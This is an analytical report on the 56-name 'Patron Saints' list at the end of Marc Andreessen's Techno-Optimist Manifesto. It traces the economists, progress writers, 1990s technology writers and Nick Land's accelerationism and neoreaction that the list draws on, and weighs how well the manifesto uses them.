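# The "patron saints" list in Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto

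## The manifesto and the 56 names at its end

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is an essay that the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published on 16 October 2023. It ends with a list of 56 names under the heading "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism". The list includes Adam Smith, Friedrich Hayek, Ada Lovelace, Andy Warhol, the Italian poet and early Fascist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, and an anonymous X account, @BasedBeffJezos.

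Andreessen made his name as a programmer who co-wrote Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded Netscape, according to an interview introduction in the newsletter Faster, Please! He later co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and sat on Facebook's board. Dave Karpf, in *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?*, calls him "a thought-leader among tech influentials", which is one reason his reading recommendations matter to people outside his firm.

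### What the manifesto argues

The essay runs to about 5,200 words in 15 parts, the last of which is the list. Much of it consists of one-sentence paragraphs, and Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*, counted 113 uses of the phrase "We believe". Andreessen argues that economic growth comes only from population, natural resources and technology. Because populations in rich countries are falling and natural resources are limited, he concludes that technology is the only lasting source. He considers free markets the best way to organise a technological economy because prices carry scattered information that no central planner could gather, which is Hayek's "knowledge problem". Following the British philosopher Nick Land, he calls the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine". He expects it to spiral upward for ever, making intelligence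 and energy so cheap that the price of nearly everything falls, and allowing the human population to grow to 50 billion or more.

Andreessen uses "techno-optimism" to mean the belief that technology, driven by free markets, is the main source of human progress. The word is older than his essay and also covers milder views. In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher describes weak and strong forms, all of which give technology a key role in making things go well. Andreessen's form is strong, since he writes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology causes.

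He applies this to AI without reservation, calling AI a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He argues that slowing AI down therefore causes deaths, and he calls these preventable deaths "a form of murder".

The essay also has a section called "The Enemy", in which Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology, in which he includes sustainability, social responsibility, tech ethics, risk management and "existential risk", the worry that some technology could wipe out humanity. His other enemies include socialism, central planning and the precautionary principle, which is roughly the rule that a new technology should wait until its makers have shown it to be safe. But he also lists monopolies, cartels, regulatory capture, and "the ivory tower"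 and its experts.

Andreessen also says he believes in accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". In general, accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological and capitalist change, and its versions differ on whether humans benefit. In Andreessen's version they do, because the machine, he insists, "works for us". Fortune (2023), in a report on his posts during the turmoil over Sam Altman's firing from OpenAI, described the idea more negatively, as the pursuit of radical social change even at the expense of stability in the present. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022. Its followers want companies to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible.

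### The list

Andreessen introduces the names with a single sentence: "In lieu of detailed endnotes and citations, read the work of these people". He promises that whoever does so will become a techno-optimist too. He gives no book titles or reasons for his choices. The three X accounts come first and the other 53 entries follow alphabetically by first name, so nothing can be read into the order. Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, for example, appears between Elting Morison, a historian of technology, and the French free-trader Frédéric Bastiat.

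The list gives only names, so a few entries are hard to identify. "Paul Johnson" is probably the conservative British historian, though other writers share the name. "William Lewis" is almost certainly William W. Lewis, a former director of the McKinsey Global Institute and the author of *The Power of Productivity*, a book on why poor countries stay poor. According to Upcarta, a site that collects recommendations, Andreessen praised Lewis's book in April 2020 for showing how productivity growth creates more jobs and higher wages, which is also a central claim of the manifesto.

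John Galt, the hero of Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, is on the list despite having no work to read, while Rand herself is missing. The blog Observational Epidemiology, in *Your chance to see Martin Shkreli unironically say "Pay it forward"* (2023), found this curious. The Atlas Society's *The Romance of Industry* (2024), an admiring essay from an organisation devoted to Rand's philosophy, takes "John Galt" as an indirect way of naming her and calls Andreessen "strangely coy" about it. Rand's absence is more noticeable because the list includes Isabel Paterson and Rose Wilder Lane. Both women published defences of individual liberty in 1943, the year of Rand's *The Fountainhead*, and Doherty (2005), in *Our Forgotten Goddess*, counts the three books as founding documents of modern libertarianism. Hersey, in *Freedom's Furies*, repeats an old nickname for the trio, "the three furies of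 modern libertarianism". Andreessen is unlikely to have meant to hide Rand's influence, since, as the Atlas Society points out, he has posted excerpts from her work on social media.

Among the X accounts on the list, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord are advocates of e/acc, and @PessimistsArc is Pessimists Archive. Its curator is the writer and designer Louis Anslow, according to Devcon's conference page *Louis Anslow*. He spoke at the conference about why people misjudge new technologies.

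The table sorts all 56 entries into groups. The grouping is this report's own, and several people could fit in more than one group. Thomas Sowell is a social theorist as well as an economist, and Virginia Postrel also belongs with the technology writers of the 1990s. The last column gives the number of people in each group whom Andreessen also names in the manifesto's main text.

| Family | Entries | What they have in common | Named in the text |
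|---|---|---|---|
| Classical economists, Austrians and their heirs | Adam Smith, David Ricardo, Frédéric Bastiat, Ludwig von Mises, Friedrich Hayek, Israel Kirzner, Joseph Schumpeter, Milton Friedman, David Friedman, Thomas Sowell | Theory and defence of markets, trade and enterprise | 6 of 10 |
| Economists and historians of growth, development and innovation | Brad DeLong, Calestous Juma, Clayton Christensen, Dambisa Moyo, Deirdre McCloskey, Elting Morison, Joel Mokyr, Paul Collier, Paul Romer, William Lewis, William Nordhaus | Why some societies grow rich, and how new technology spreads | 3 of 11 |
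| Writers on progress | David Deutsch, Johan Norberg, Julian Simon, Marian Tupy, Matt Ridley, Virginia Postrel | Life has improved and can go on improving | 3 of 6 |
| Libertarian authors of the 1940s, with Galt | Isabel Paterson, Rose Wilder Lane, John Galt | American individualism against the state | 0 of 3 |
| Technology writers of the 1990s | George Gilder, Kevin Kelly, Louis Rossetto, Stewart Brand | Enthusiasm for computers and the early internet | 0 of 4 |
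| Inventors and scientists | Ada Lovelace, Bertrand Russell, Buckminster Fuller, Doug Engelbart, John von Neumann, Ray Kurzweil, Richard Feynman, Stephen Wolfram | Computing, mathematics, physics and design | 3 of 8 |
| Elite theorists, historians and critics of intellectuals | Vilfredo Pareto, James Burnham, Martin Gurri, Neven Sesardić, Paul Johnson, Frederick Jackson Turner | Who holds power, and how far to trust them; Turner, the historian of the American frontier, fits loosely | 0 of 6 |
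| Marinetti, Nietzsche and Land | Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, Friedrich Nietzsche, Nick Land | Struggle, greatness and forces that overrun ordinary life | 2 of 3 |
| X accounts | @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @PessimistsArc | Online advocacy of technology | 0 of 3 |
| Hard to place | Andy Warhol, James Carse | An artist and a scholar of religion | 2 of 2 |

The first three rows hold 27 of the 56 entries. A reactionary reading rests on only seven: Marinetti, Nietzsche, Land, the two e/acc accounts, and Pareto and Burnham, who held that an organised minority rules every society, including democracies. But these counts can't settle whether that reading is right, because Andreessen could have listed economists without including Marinetti. Observational Epidemiology argues that the obscure entries are the most informative, and that Andreessen probably doesn't know much of Russell's or Warhol's work.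 This is more plausible for Russell, who appears nowhere else in the manifesto, than for Warhol, whom Andreessen quotes at length on how the President and "the bum on the corner" drink the same Coke. Andreessen makes the same point about smartphones and chatbots.

There is no sign that Andreessen has changed the list. In 2026 the copies on his firm's site and his Substack had the same names in the same order. An audio reading from the day of publication, Metacast's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), ends with a chapter called "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism". Two early critiques, one from Observational Epidemiology and the other Current Affairs's *'Techno-Optimism' is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023), together mention nine of the entries, and all nine are still there. For most of the other 47, the only evidence is that the two later copies agree, so a small early edit remains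 possible.

### The list against the text

If the list serves as endnotes, its names should match the people Andreessen draws on. They match only in part, as he names 19 of the 56 in the body of the manifesto or in the three quotations that open it.

Seven of the 19 appear in the part on markets, where Andreessen relies on them for much of his argument. He uses Smith's butcher and baker to show that trade works without kindness. He cites David Friedman's claim that people do things for others only out of love, for money or under force, and adds that love doesn't scale and force has failed. He takes from Nordhaus the estimate that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of its economic value and the other 98% goes to society. He argues that machines will not leave people without work, based on Ricardo's comparative advantage (even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things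 from others) and Milton Friedman's remark that human wants are infinite. His case against planning comes from Hayek, and his description of markets as a game that never ends comes from Carse.

The remaining twelve play smaller roles. An epigraph from Tupy describes the sudden rise in living standards after 1700, and a line from Collier describes the harm that lack of growth does. Andreessen borrows the techno-capital machine from Land and a law of accelerating returns from Kurzweil. On abundance he cites Warhol, Fuller and Simon, who considered people "the ultimate resource". He draws on Sowell and DeLong to deny that he is a utopian, and on Feynman to support distrust of experts. He uses Nietzsche's Last Man to represent what the manifesto opposes, and near the end he cites Deutsch on the duty to be optimistic. The part on AI cites nobody, so the claim about murder rests on Andreessen's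 own reasoning.

Andreessen paraphrases Marinetti in the part called "Becoming Technological Supermen" but credits the words only to "a manifesto of a different time and place". A reader who doesn't recognise the passage can't connect it with Marinetti's name in the list.

The other 36 entries appear only in the list, among them McCloskey, Schumpeter, Romer, Burnham and both e/acc accounts. They include four whole families: the libertarians of the 1940s, the technology writers, the X accounts, and the row with Pareto and Burnham. Some of these people have probably still left traces in the text. When Andreessen writes that the physical frontier on Earth is closed and the technological one wide open, he is using Turner's best-known theme. The manifesto's opening reminds Karpf of Louis Rossetto, who co-founded *Wired* magazine, and the lines that begin "We had a problem of" remind the Atlas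 Society of a speech from *The Fountainhead*. For others, including Burnham and Pareto, readers have to guess which of their ideas Andreessen had in mind.

The list doesn't work as a substitute for endnotes, because it also omits people whom the manifesto quotes or cites. Thomas Edison and the novelist Walker Percy, who supply the other two epigraphs, are missing. So are the economist Nicholas Stern, Richard Nixon, the atomic energy commissioner Thomas Murray and the actress Carrie Fisher, all of whom Andreessen quotes or cites with approval. He names no source anywhere for some of his boldest factual claims, such as that the precautionary principle was invented to stop civilian nuclear power.

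It might still be an honest reading list. Andreessen had praised Lewis's book three years earlier. In a conversation about the manifesto, first aired in October 2023 and later reissued (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2026), his business partner Ben Horowitz plugs *When Reason Goes on Holiday*, by Sesardić, another of the 36, and says Andreessen recommended it to him. Neither man seems to have expected trouble over the names. When a listener in the same conversation asks what they had thought would be most controversial, Horowitz says the economics, and Andreessen says he doesn't know (transcript in StationLM's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, 2026).

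But people don't usually call the writers on a reading list saints. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, reads the manifesto as "an apostolic credo for the Religion of Progress". On that reading, Andreessen is claiming the people listed as intellectual forebears, which raises the question of whether they would agree with him. Farrell grants that Hayek might seem a surprising patron for this creed, since Hayek fiercely attacked what he called the "religion of the engineers", but he still names Hayek as its true prophet in his title.

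Other readers consider the manifesto political. Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", but *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) rejected that claim the day after the manifesto appeared. *everything looks like a nail*, from the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, cites Hayek, Mises and Galt as evidence that the essay defends libertarian economics. Land and Marinetti suggest a different politics, since neither was a libertarian of that kind. It is unclear whether the list is a set of books that Andreessen found useful, a claim of descent, or a signal to political allies, and if it is a signal, which allies it is meant for.

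## The case for reading it as a canon of markets and progress

Economists, historians of growth and writers on progress make up nearly half the list, and by 2025 five of them had won the Nobel prize in economics: Hayek, Milton Friedman, Paul Romer, William Nordhaus and Joel Mokyr. Although they disagree about a good deal, nearly all of them think that living standards rise when many people are free to try new things, keep some of the gains and copy what works. That idea belongs to classical liberalism, the tradition of free markets, limited government and individual rights that runs from Adam Smith to Hayek. On this reading, Marinetti and Land are odd inclusions in a respectable list, and anyone who followed Andreessen's advice to read the people on it would mostly learn economics.

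Some conservative readers took the manifesto in this spirit. Levin (2024), in *For Whom Shall We Build?*, welcomes it as a rejection of despair and passivity and thinks it mostly avoids utopianism. How accurate this reading is depends on what the listed authors argued and how much of it Andreessen's summary keeps.

### Prices, wants and jobs

Hayek set out the knowledge problem in a short 1945 article, "The Use of Knowledge in Society". He argued that nobody ever has all the facts about resources and wants in one place. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as a shipper's knowledge of which vessels are sailing half empty. Defenders of planning had assumed that a central office could collect all these facts and then work out the best use of everything.

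His main example is tin. If a mine closes or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price goes up. Buyers respond by using less tin or looking for a substitute. They need to know only the price to do this, and hardly any of them know why it rose.

Andreessen reports Hayek's conclusion fairly when he places information "on the edges", with the people closest to the buyer, but he goes further than Hayek in saying that the centre "knows nothing". Hayek granted in the same article that a well-chosen body of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, and objected only to treating it as the only knowledge. He also accepted, in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), that prices miss some harms to third parties, including factory smoke and deforestation. These concessions matter because Andreessen uses Hayek against regulators of nuclear power and AI, where people argue largely about technical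 risks and harm to bystanders.

Andreessen gives no source for Milton Friedman's remark about infinite wants, but it is close to the starting point of Friedman's textbook *Price Theory*, which is that economic problems exist because means are scarce and people have many competing ends. Andreessen uses the remark to argue that job growth can go on for ever. He reasons that when a machine makes something cheaper, buyers spend the savings on something else, which somebody has to produce, and that their wants never run out.

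The argument skips two steps. A want becomes demand only when the person has money to spend, and demand for goods becomes demand for human labour only while people can do some of the work more cheaply than machines. Andreessen cites Ricardo's comparative advantage here, which implies that people gain by trading with a more productive partner, but it doesn't limit how far their wages can fall. Friedman himself proposed a "negative income tax" in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), which would pay cash to people whose earnings fell below a set level. Andreessen rejects a similar policy, universal basic income, because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals".

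### Simon and the five metals

The American economist Julian Simon argued in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that population growth causes shortages, but that the resulting higher prices give people a reason to search for new supplies, waste less or invent a replacement. They often end up with something cheaper than before. He concluded that human ingenuity is the most important resource and that a larger population has more of it.

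In 1980 Simon offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968), accepted with two colleagues. They picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and put an imaginary $200 into each. If the same quantities cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would.

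Tin cost $8.72 a pound in 1980, so $200 bought about 23 pounds. Ten years later the price was $3.88 and the same tin was worth about $89, or about $56 in 1980 dollars, because American consumer prices had risen by roughly 58%. Chromium fell only from $3.90 to $3.70 a pound, so $200 worth in 1980 was still worth $190 in 1990, or about $120 after inflation. The real prices of all five metals fell during a decade in which the world's population grew by more than 800 million. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

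Simon was also lucky in his decade. For example, an international cartel that had propped up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. In "Luck or Skill?" (2010), the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than Simon. The bet is good evidence against Ehrlich's forecast of imminent scarcity but weak evidence for a general law.

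Andreessen borrows Simon's phrase and his case for a larger population. But Andreessen's argument that only technology can sustain growth relies on "sharp limits, both real and political" to the use of natural resources. Simon, who shared his enthusiasm for invention, spent much of his book denying that such limits exist in any sense that matters to an economist.

### Deutsch's optimism and Popper's

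David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, argues more generally in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that if the laws of physics don't forbid something, the only obstacle to achieving it is not knowing how. When asked what he was optimistic about, he answered in *About Whether Solutions in General Are Possible* (2007) that solutions are always possible, because nothing in physics limits human improvement to "this far and no further". He did not promise that people would find those solutions.

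The condition is knowledge. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking that knowledge begins as guesswork and improves as people find the errors in it (Quillette, 2019). Andreessen's claim that more technology can solve any material problem leaves out this search for errors. The economist Joshua Gans noticed the omission, though he doesn't mention Popper. He argues that technology advances partly because pessimists challenge it, and that a society made up entirely of techno-optimists would probably end in "technological frustration". Andreessen praises free inquiry, but he also lists "tech ethics" and "risk management", two organised ways of looking for errors, among the names of what he sees as a campaign against technology.

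Deutsch also fits awkwardly with Thomas Sowell. In *A Conflict of Visions* (1987), Sowell contrasted a "constrained vision", in which human nature sets firm limits on politics, with an "unconstrained" one, in which reason can remake society. Andreessen says he holds the first and lists the second among his enemies, but Quillette applied the phrase "unconstrained vision" to Deutsch as praise. The clash is partly verbal, because one can believe, as Andreessen probably does, that people will always be selfish and also that they can go on learning without limit.

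Andreessen's closing quotation from Deutsch, about our "duty to be optimistic", comes from a tweet in which Deutsch wrote that he was paraphrasing Popper, according to Quote Differ, a site that compares quotations with their originals. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, quoted the tweet but left out the mention of Popper and the quotation marks Deutsch had put around "accepted". Andreessen's text has both changes, so he may have copied it from Schmidt, or both men may have used the same faulty copy.

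Popper's passage in *The Myth of the Framework* is very close to Deutsch's. As Quote Differ reproduces it, Popper wrote that "it is our duty to remain optimists", that everyone shares responsibility for the future, and that we should fight for a better world instead of prophesying evil. Deutsch acknowledged the source, introducing the duty with "as Popper put it" in a passage reprinted by New York Moves. So the last thinker Andreessen quotes before the list is repeating an idea from Popper, who isn't on it. Popper would have fit the list awkwardly, since he defended "piecemeal social engineering", meaning small reforms that a government tests and corrects, and Andreessen criticizes the ivory tower for "social engineering".

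The quotation also fits poorly with the rest of the manifesto. Popper and Deutsch derive the duty to be optimistic from the fact that the future is open and could go wrong, but Andreessen describes a techno-capital machine that "never ends" and spirals continuously upward.

### Why attitudes might matter

Tupy's epigraph ends with the question of what caused the sudden rise in living standards. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey gave one of the best-known answers in three books published between 2006 and 2016. McCloskey's website lists a chair in liberal thought at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Income per head in the richest countries has risen about thirtyfold since 1800. McCloskey argues that savings, trade, property law and empire can't explain a change of that size, because many earlier societies had all of them and stayed poor. McCloskey's explanation is that people,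 first in the Netherlands and then in Britain, began to respect merchants and inventors and to leave them alone. This gave ordinary people the liberty to try out ideas and the dignity of being admired for it.

This thesis does more than any other on the list to explain why Andreessen wrote a manifesto. If respect for innovation made the world rich, contempt for it could make the world poor, and a "demoralization campaign" would be a serious economic threat. Karpf complains that Andreessen asks almost nothing practical of the public and sums up his advice as "Just clap harder". McCloskey's thesis offers an answer, since it holds that public respect for innovation started modern growth. Other economic historians give more weight to coal, wages or political institutions, so Andreessen is relying on one side of an unsettled debate.

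Joel Mokyr, who is also on Andreessen's list, argues that inventions kept coming after 1750, when earlier bursts had faded, because craftsmen and scientists had begun to share knowledge of why techniques worked as well as how to use them. He adds that growth needs a society open to change, since people who lose from a new technology will try to block it. Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for this work. The other half went to Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for a mathematical theory of "creative destruction", the process by which new products drive out old ones. Joseph Schumpeter, another name on the list, had made that idea famous. The prize suggests that Andreessen chose well among growth economists, but not that he drew the right policies from their work.

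### Does society really get 98%?

The manifesto contains few numbers, and the most striking is Nordhaus's 2%, from which Andreessen concludes that innovation is "philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

Nordhaus did make this estimate. He measured what he called Schumpeterian profits, the extra profits that firms earn by innovating, in the American nonfarm economy from 1948 to 2001. According to the summary in NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, innovators at first capture about 7% of the benefit of what they create, and those profits then shrink by 20% a year. At that rate, an innovator's share falls to 5.6% after one year and to less than 1% after ten, while the public continues to enjoy the whole benefit. Over the full life of an innovation, the innovator's share comes to 2.2%.

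That makes the ratio about 44 to 1, so Andreessen's rounding overstates it slightly. Free-market economists had liked the number long before he used it. Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004) put it as $2.20 paid for every $100 of benefit, and Cafe Hayek (2018) cited it again when Nordhaus and Romer shared the Nobel prize.

"Philanthropic" is harder to defend. Philanthropists choose to give their money away, whereas Nordhaus's innovators lose most of the value they create because rivals catch up and prices fall. They would keep more if they could, and patents exist to help them do so. The figure is also an average for a whole economy, so it doesn't show how much a dominant software company keeps. The data stop in 2001, before Google or Facebook had earned much. The figure doesn't cover who receives the other 98%, or harms such as pollution that never enter a firm's accounts.

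In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) used the result to explain the 1990s bubble in technology shares. In the example that NBER reports, new technology firms add about $75 billion a year in benefits to society. If their owners could keep 90% of such gains, the firms' value should rise by about $6 trillion, close to the stock market's actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If owners keep only 2.2%, share prices on that scale made no sense. Investors, in his account, had confused the value of an invention with the profit from owning it. Andreessen's company Netscape went public in 1995.

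The number can also support a case for government spending. In Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the economics blogger Noah Smith accepts that innovators keep little of the value they create, and says this is what Andreessen means by philanthropy. But economists call such a spillover a positive externality and expect markets to produce too little of anything that has one, because few people will devote their lives to research that mostly benefits strangers. Noah Smith therefore supports public research funding and tax credits, and thinks both are far too low. If Nordhaus's 98% figure is right, it supports this conclusion more directly than Andreessen's.

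### 1993 again

The manifesto descends more directly from the work of four technology writers on the list, George Gilder, Kevin Kelly, Louis Rossetto and Stewart Brand, than from Hayek or Adam Smith. Brand published the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools for self-reliant living, in 1968. Kelly was the first executive editor of Rossetto's magazine, *Wired*, which launched in 1993. Gilder, who had already written a bestselling defence of low taxes, helped write "A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age", a 1994 manifesto for deregulated cyberspace.

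Karpf, who has studied the magazine's archive, says reading Andreessen made him ask whether "it's 1993 again". Rossetto, Karpf recalls, used to argue that governments and the media were frightening people away from the internet to hold on to power, and that only pessimism could stop progress. Rossetto was still calling for "militant optimism" in 2018. Andreessen's claim that the public is being lied to about technology has the same structure, and it doesn't come from the economists on his list.

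Karpf objects that the idea has since been tested for 30 years. In 1993 the Cold War had just ended, the commercial internet had hardly begun, and the technology industry was small, so people could judge it only by its promise. By 2023 its founders were enormously rich and lightly regulated, and Karpf says the results are a wide wealth gap, powerful monopolies and a worsening climate. He cites the line "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels" as evidence that Andreessen doesn't read economists.

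This is too harsh on the optimists in one respect. Computing and communication did become as cheap and widespread as they had predicted, and Andreessen can fairly claim some credit for that through his work on the browser. Most of Karpf's evidence concerns who gained and who held power, which the *Wired* writers expected markets to sort out. That prediction was much less accurate, and Andreessen repeats it without discussing how it turned out.

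### Saints who might object

Farrell's objection concerns Hayek, who used the phrase "religion of the engineers" for the creed of Henri de Saint-Simon's followers, French thinkers of the early 19th century who wanted experts to reorganise society on scientific lines. Farrell compares a line from one of their journals, about humanity's destiny to exploit and modify nature, with Andreessen's boast that "the lightning works for us". He grants that the Saint-Simonians glorified the state while Andreessen glorifies markets. But he thinks both dismiss present disagreements by appealing to a grand future, and both treat opponents of a small elite as enemies of progress.

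Andreessen has a partial reply, since he wants people with local knowledge to make decisions and condemns anyone who plays God, whereas the Saint-Simonians wanted the reverse. Farrell's objection to Andreessen's certainty is stronger. Hayek valued competition because nobody can know its results in advance, but Andreessen claims to know a good deal about them, including a thousandfold increase in energy use. Farrell doesn't argue that Andreessen simply misread Hayek, though. He notes that Hayek gave rich elites a leading part in guiding progress, and that Schumpeter saw general benefits in monopoly, which Andreessen counts among his enemies.

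Brad DeLong, who served in Bill Clinton's Treasury, fits less well. Andreessen takes a phrase from DeLong's history of the 20th century, *Slouching Towards Utopia*, and uses it to mean steady improvement by imperfect people. But in DeLong's account, technology made humanity far richer after 1870, while societies kept failing to share and use the wealth well. According to Commonweal, he frames the period as a contest between Hayek, for whom the market gives and takes away, and the economic historian Karl Polanyi, for whom the market exists to serve people. People demand rights that markets don't protect, such as the right to a stable community or a secure income. "Let the market start destroying 'society'", DeLong writes in notes to a podcast, and society will try to destroy the market order in return.

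Brad DeLong doesn't side with Hayek in *Slouching Towards Utopia*. In a passage quoted by the Claremont Review of Books, he says the best arrangement so far was the post-war "shotgun marriage" of Hayek and Polanyi, blessed by John Maynard Keynes, which combined markets with a large welfare state and active government. Karpf concludes that Andreessen "obviously has not actually read" the book. Karpf can't know that, but the manifesto uses little of the book beyond its title.

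McCloskey shares far more of Andreessen's politics but is still an awkward choice for the list. *The Bourgeois Virtues* (2006) criticizes economists who explain commercial life by self-interest alone, and argues that markets also depend on love, justice, faith and temperance. Andreessen writes that love doesn't scale and concludes, "Let's stick with money." His list of values begins with ambition and aggression. McCloskey credits modern wealth to the equal dignity of ordinary people, an explanation that fits poorly with the manifesto's talk of "conquerors" and "apex predators".

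DeLong, McCloskey and David Friedman don't seem to have commented publicly on being listed. Virginia Postrel did, and she objected to Marinetti's inclusion. The others' silence doesn't mean they approve, and Andreessen didn't claim that anyone had endorsed him.

Noah Smith's October 2023 response in Noahpinion shows how much of the manifesto a sympathetic economist could keep. Smith endorses the manifesto but revises it. He distinguishes "passive" optimists, who expect technology to advance and do good whatever people do, from "active" ones, who think this depends on good policy, and counts himself mainly among the second group. He also removes statism, bureaucracy and monopoly from Andreessen's list of enemies. He argues that government agencies helped create the internet and mRNA vaccines, that competent officials can approve projects faster than courts can, and that the transistor came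 from the laboratories of a telephone monopoly. He defends sustainability too, arguing that new technology makes it possible.

Karpf replied that this isn't techno-optimism. He calls anyone who thinks that results depend on policy a "tech pragmatist", including himself, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic. He considers Andreessen's optimism a political project to shield investors and founders from democratic control. His test case was Cruise, a company whose self-driving cars California had just ordered off its roads. One of the cars had hit a pedestrian and driven on another 20 feet, and the company had then lied to regulators about it. Karpf expected Andreessen to blame the regulators for the delay, and Noah Smith to want the company punished so that the public could trust the technology.

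Karpf is guessing at Andreessen's answer there, but the two optimists do differ, and the growth economists on the list are mostly closer to Noah Smith. Romer built his theory on the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once, and concluded that markets left alone will pay for too little research. Nordhaus won his Nobel prize for work on the economics of climate change and has argued for a carbon tax for decades. Andreessen mentions basic research once, as something that market wealth can pay for, and doesn't mention a carbon tax.

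## Nick Land and the effective accelerationists

Andreessen credits his central idea, the techno-capital machine, to Nick Land, a philosopher who expects that machine to make humanity obsolete. Land, born in Britain in 1962, taught at the University of Warwick. In 1995 he and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit there, a group that mixed philosophy with cyberpunk fiction and the occult, as the philosopher Vincent Lê recounts in the Aeon essay *The no-human future* (2026). Land resigned in the late 1990s, had a breakdown and later moved to Shanghai. His early essays are full of invented jargon, but much of their argument is based on a fairly simple idea about feedback.

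### Capitalism as a runaway process

A thermostat uses negative feedback. When a room gets too warm, it cuts the heating and the temperature falls. In positive feedback, the output strengthens the input, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the squeal grows. Engineers usually treat this as a fault that ends in breakdown. In "Circuitries" (1992), an essay in the collection *Fanged Noumena*, Land replies that this is true only of short-range runaway, which exhausts itself. He thinks there is also a long-range kind, where a process redesigns itself as it grows and so escapes the limits that would have stopped its earlier form.

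Capitalism is Land's main example. Lê explains the economic step in an interview with him, *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*. Competition forces firms to put most of their profits into better means of production, which bring in more profit to reinvest. Production, which began as a way of getting people what they wanted, becomes the purpose. Land said he agreed with a great deal of this. He also shares Hayek's idea that calculation happens through prices. For Land, a system that gathers information, solves problems and improves itself with nobody in charge is already a kind of artificial intelligence.

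This leads to the strangest claim in "Machinic Desire" (1993), that capitalism's past is really "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself from human resources. Land seems to mean this as more than a metaphor, since he still talks about "retrocausality", the future acting on the past. As a metaphor, it would mean only that if capitalism ends in machine intelligence, its earlier stages will look in hindsight like steps in building it. Land offers nothing that a sceptic could check. The philosopher Reza Negarestani, in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), suggests that a position like Land's "immunizes itself against reasons". That is a fair complaint about retrocausality, which Land's argument about feedback doesn't need.

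Land gave his best-known talk, "Meltdown", at Warwick in May 1994. It begins with the Earth "captured by a technocapital singularity", meaning a point at which technology and markets drive each other so fast that nobody can predict or control what follows. He lists the thresholds on the way there: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half as long as the last, shrinking from 256 years to one, so the series runs out in 2012. The line straight after the dates is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

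The series failed as a forecast. The line has lasted better, partly because it is vague. Land also talks about genetic engineering, cyborgs and the "dissolution of the biosphere into the technosphere", so he could mean that people will die out or that they will change until the word "human" no longer fits. In both cases human purposes stop mattering. He says man is something for capital to overcome, "a problem, drag".

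In "Machinic Desire", Land describes a capitalist trying to double $10 billion as a "servo-mechanism", a component that carries out the commands of a larger control system. He expects automated finance to absorb even capitalists this rich.

### The turn against democracy

Land began on the left. According to the editors of *Fanged Noumena*, he saw apartheid as the model for the modern nation-state and looked to women to overthrow it. McKenzie Wark's *On Nick Land*, published by Verso Books, quotes him in the 1980s on "a radical international socialism". By 2012 he was a leading voice of neoreaction, an anti-democratic and anti-egalitarian movement that developed on blogs. The movement is also called the Dark Enlightenment, after his 2012 essay *The Dark Enlightenment*.

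Much of the essay is a commentary on Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. Its main argument against democracy comes from the libertarian economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe. Hoppe argues that elected politicians control the state for only a few years and whatever they leave in the treasury goes to their rivals, so they spend it on buying votes, while a king who owns his country has a reason to preserve its value. Land equates civilisation with the willingness to wait for rewards. He concludes that democracy is close to its opposite because it teaches everyone to grab what they can now, and he writes that committed neoreactionaries see it as "doom itself".

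Yarvin's remedy is to run the state as a company, with shares, a board and a chief executive. Residents would be customers who could leave but not vote, which Land shortens to "No voice, free exit". The obstacle is "the Cathedral", Yarvin's name for the universities, media and officials who, in his view, really rule.

Politicians do often think no further than the next election. But Yarvin's models are Singapore, Hong Kong and Dubai, and most places without elections are nothing like them. Many rulers whom nobody could vote out have plundered their countries for decades. Exit also does little to protect people who have no savings or no other country willing to admit them. Land explains the wealth of democracies by saying that industry came first and voters have lived off it ever since ("Democracy consumes progress"). He would still have to explain why so many democracies kept growing for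 a century after ordinary people got the vote.

Land also writes at length about race. He calls the belief that all human groups have the same inborn potential a religious tenet, and he compares the modern horror of racism to the doctrine of original sin. He writes that stereotypes "generally have high statistical truth-value". Drawing on a series of posts by a blogger called hbdchick, he suggests that centuries without cousin marriage bred north-west Europeans to be individualistic and to trust strangers, which suited them to modern institutions. He doesn't test this idea against other explanations.

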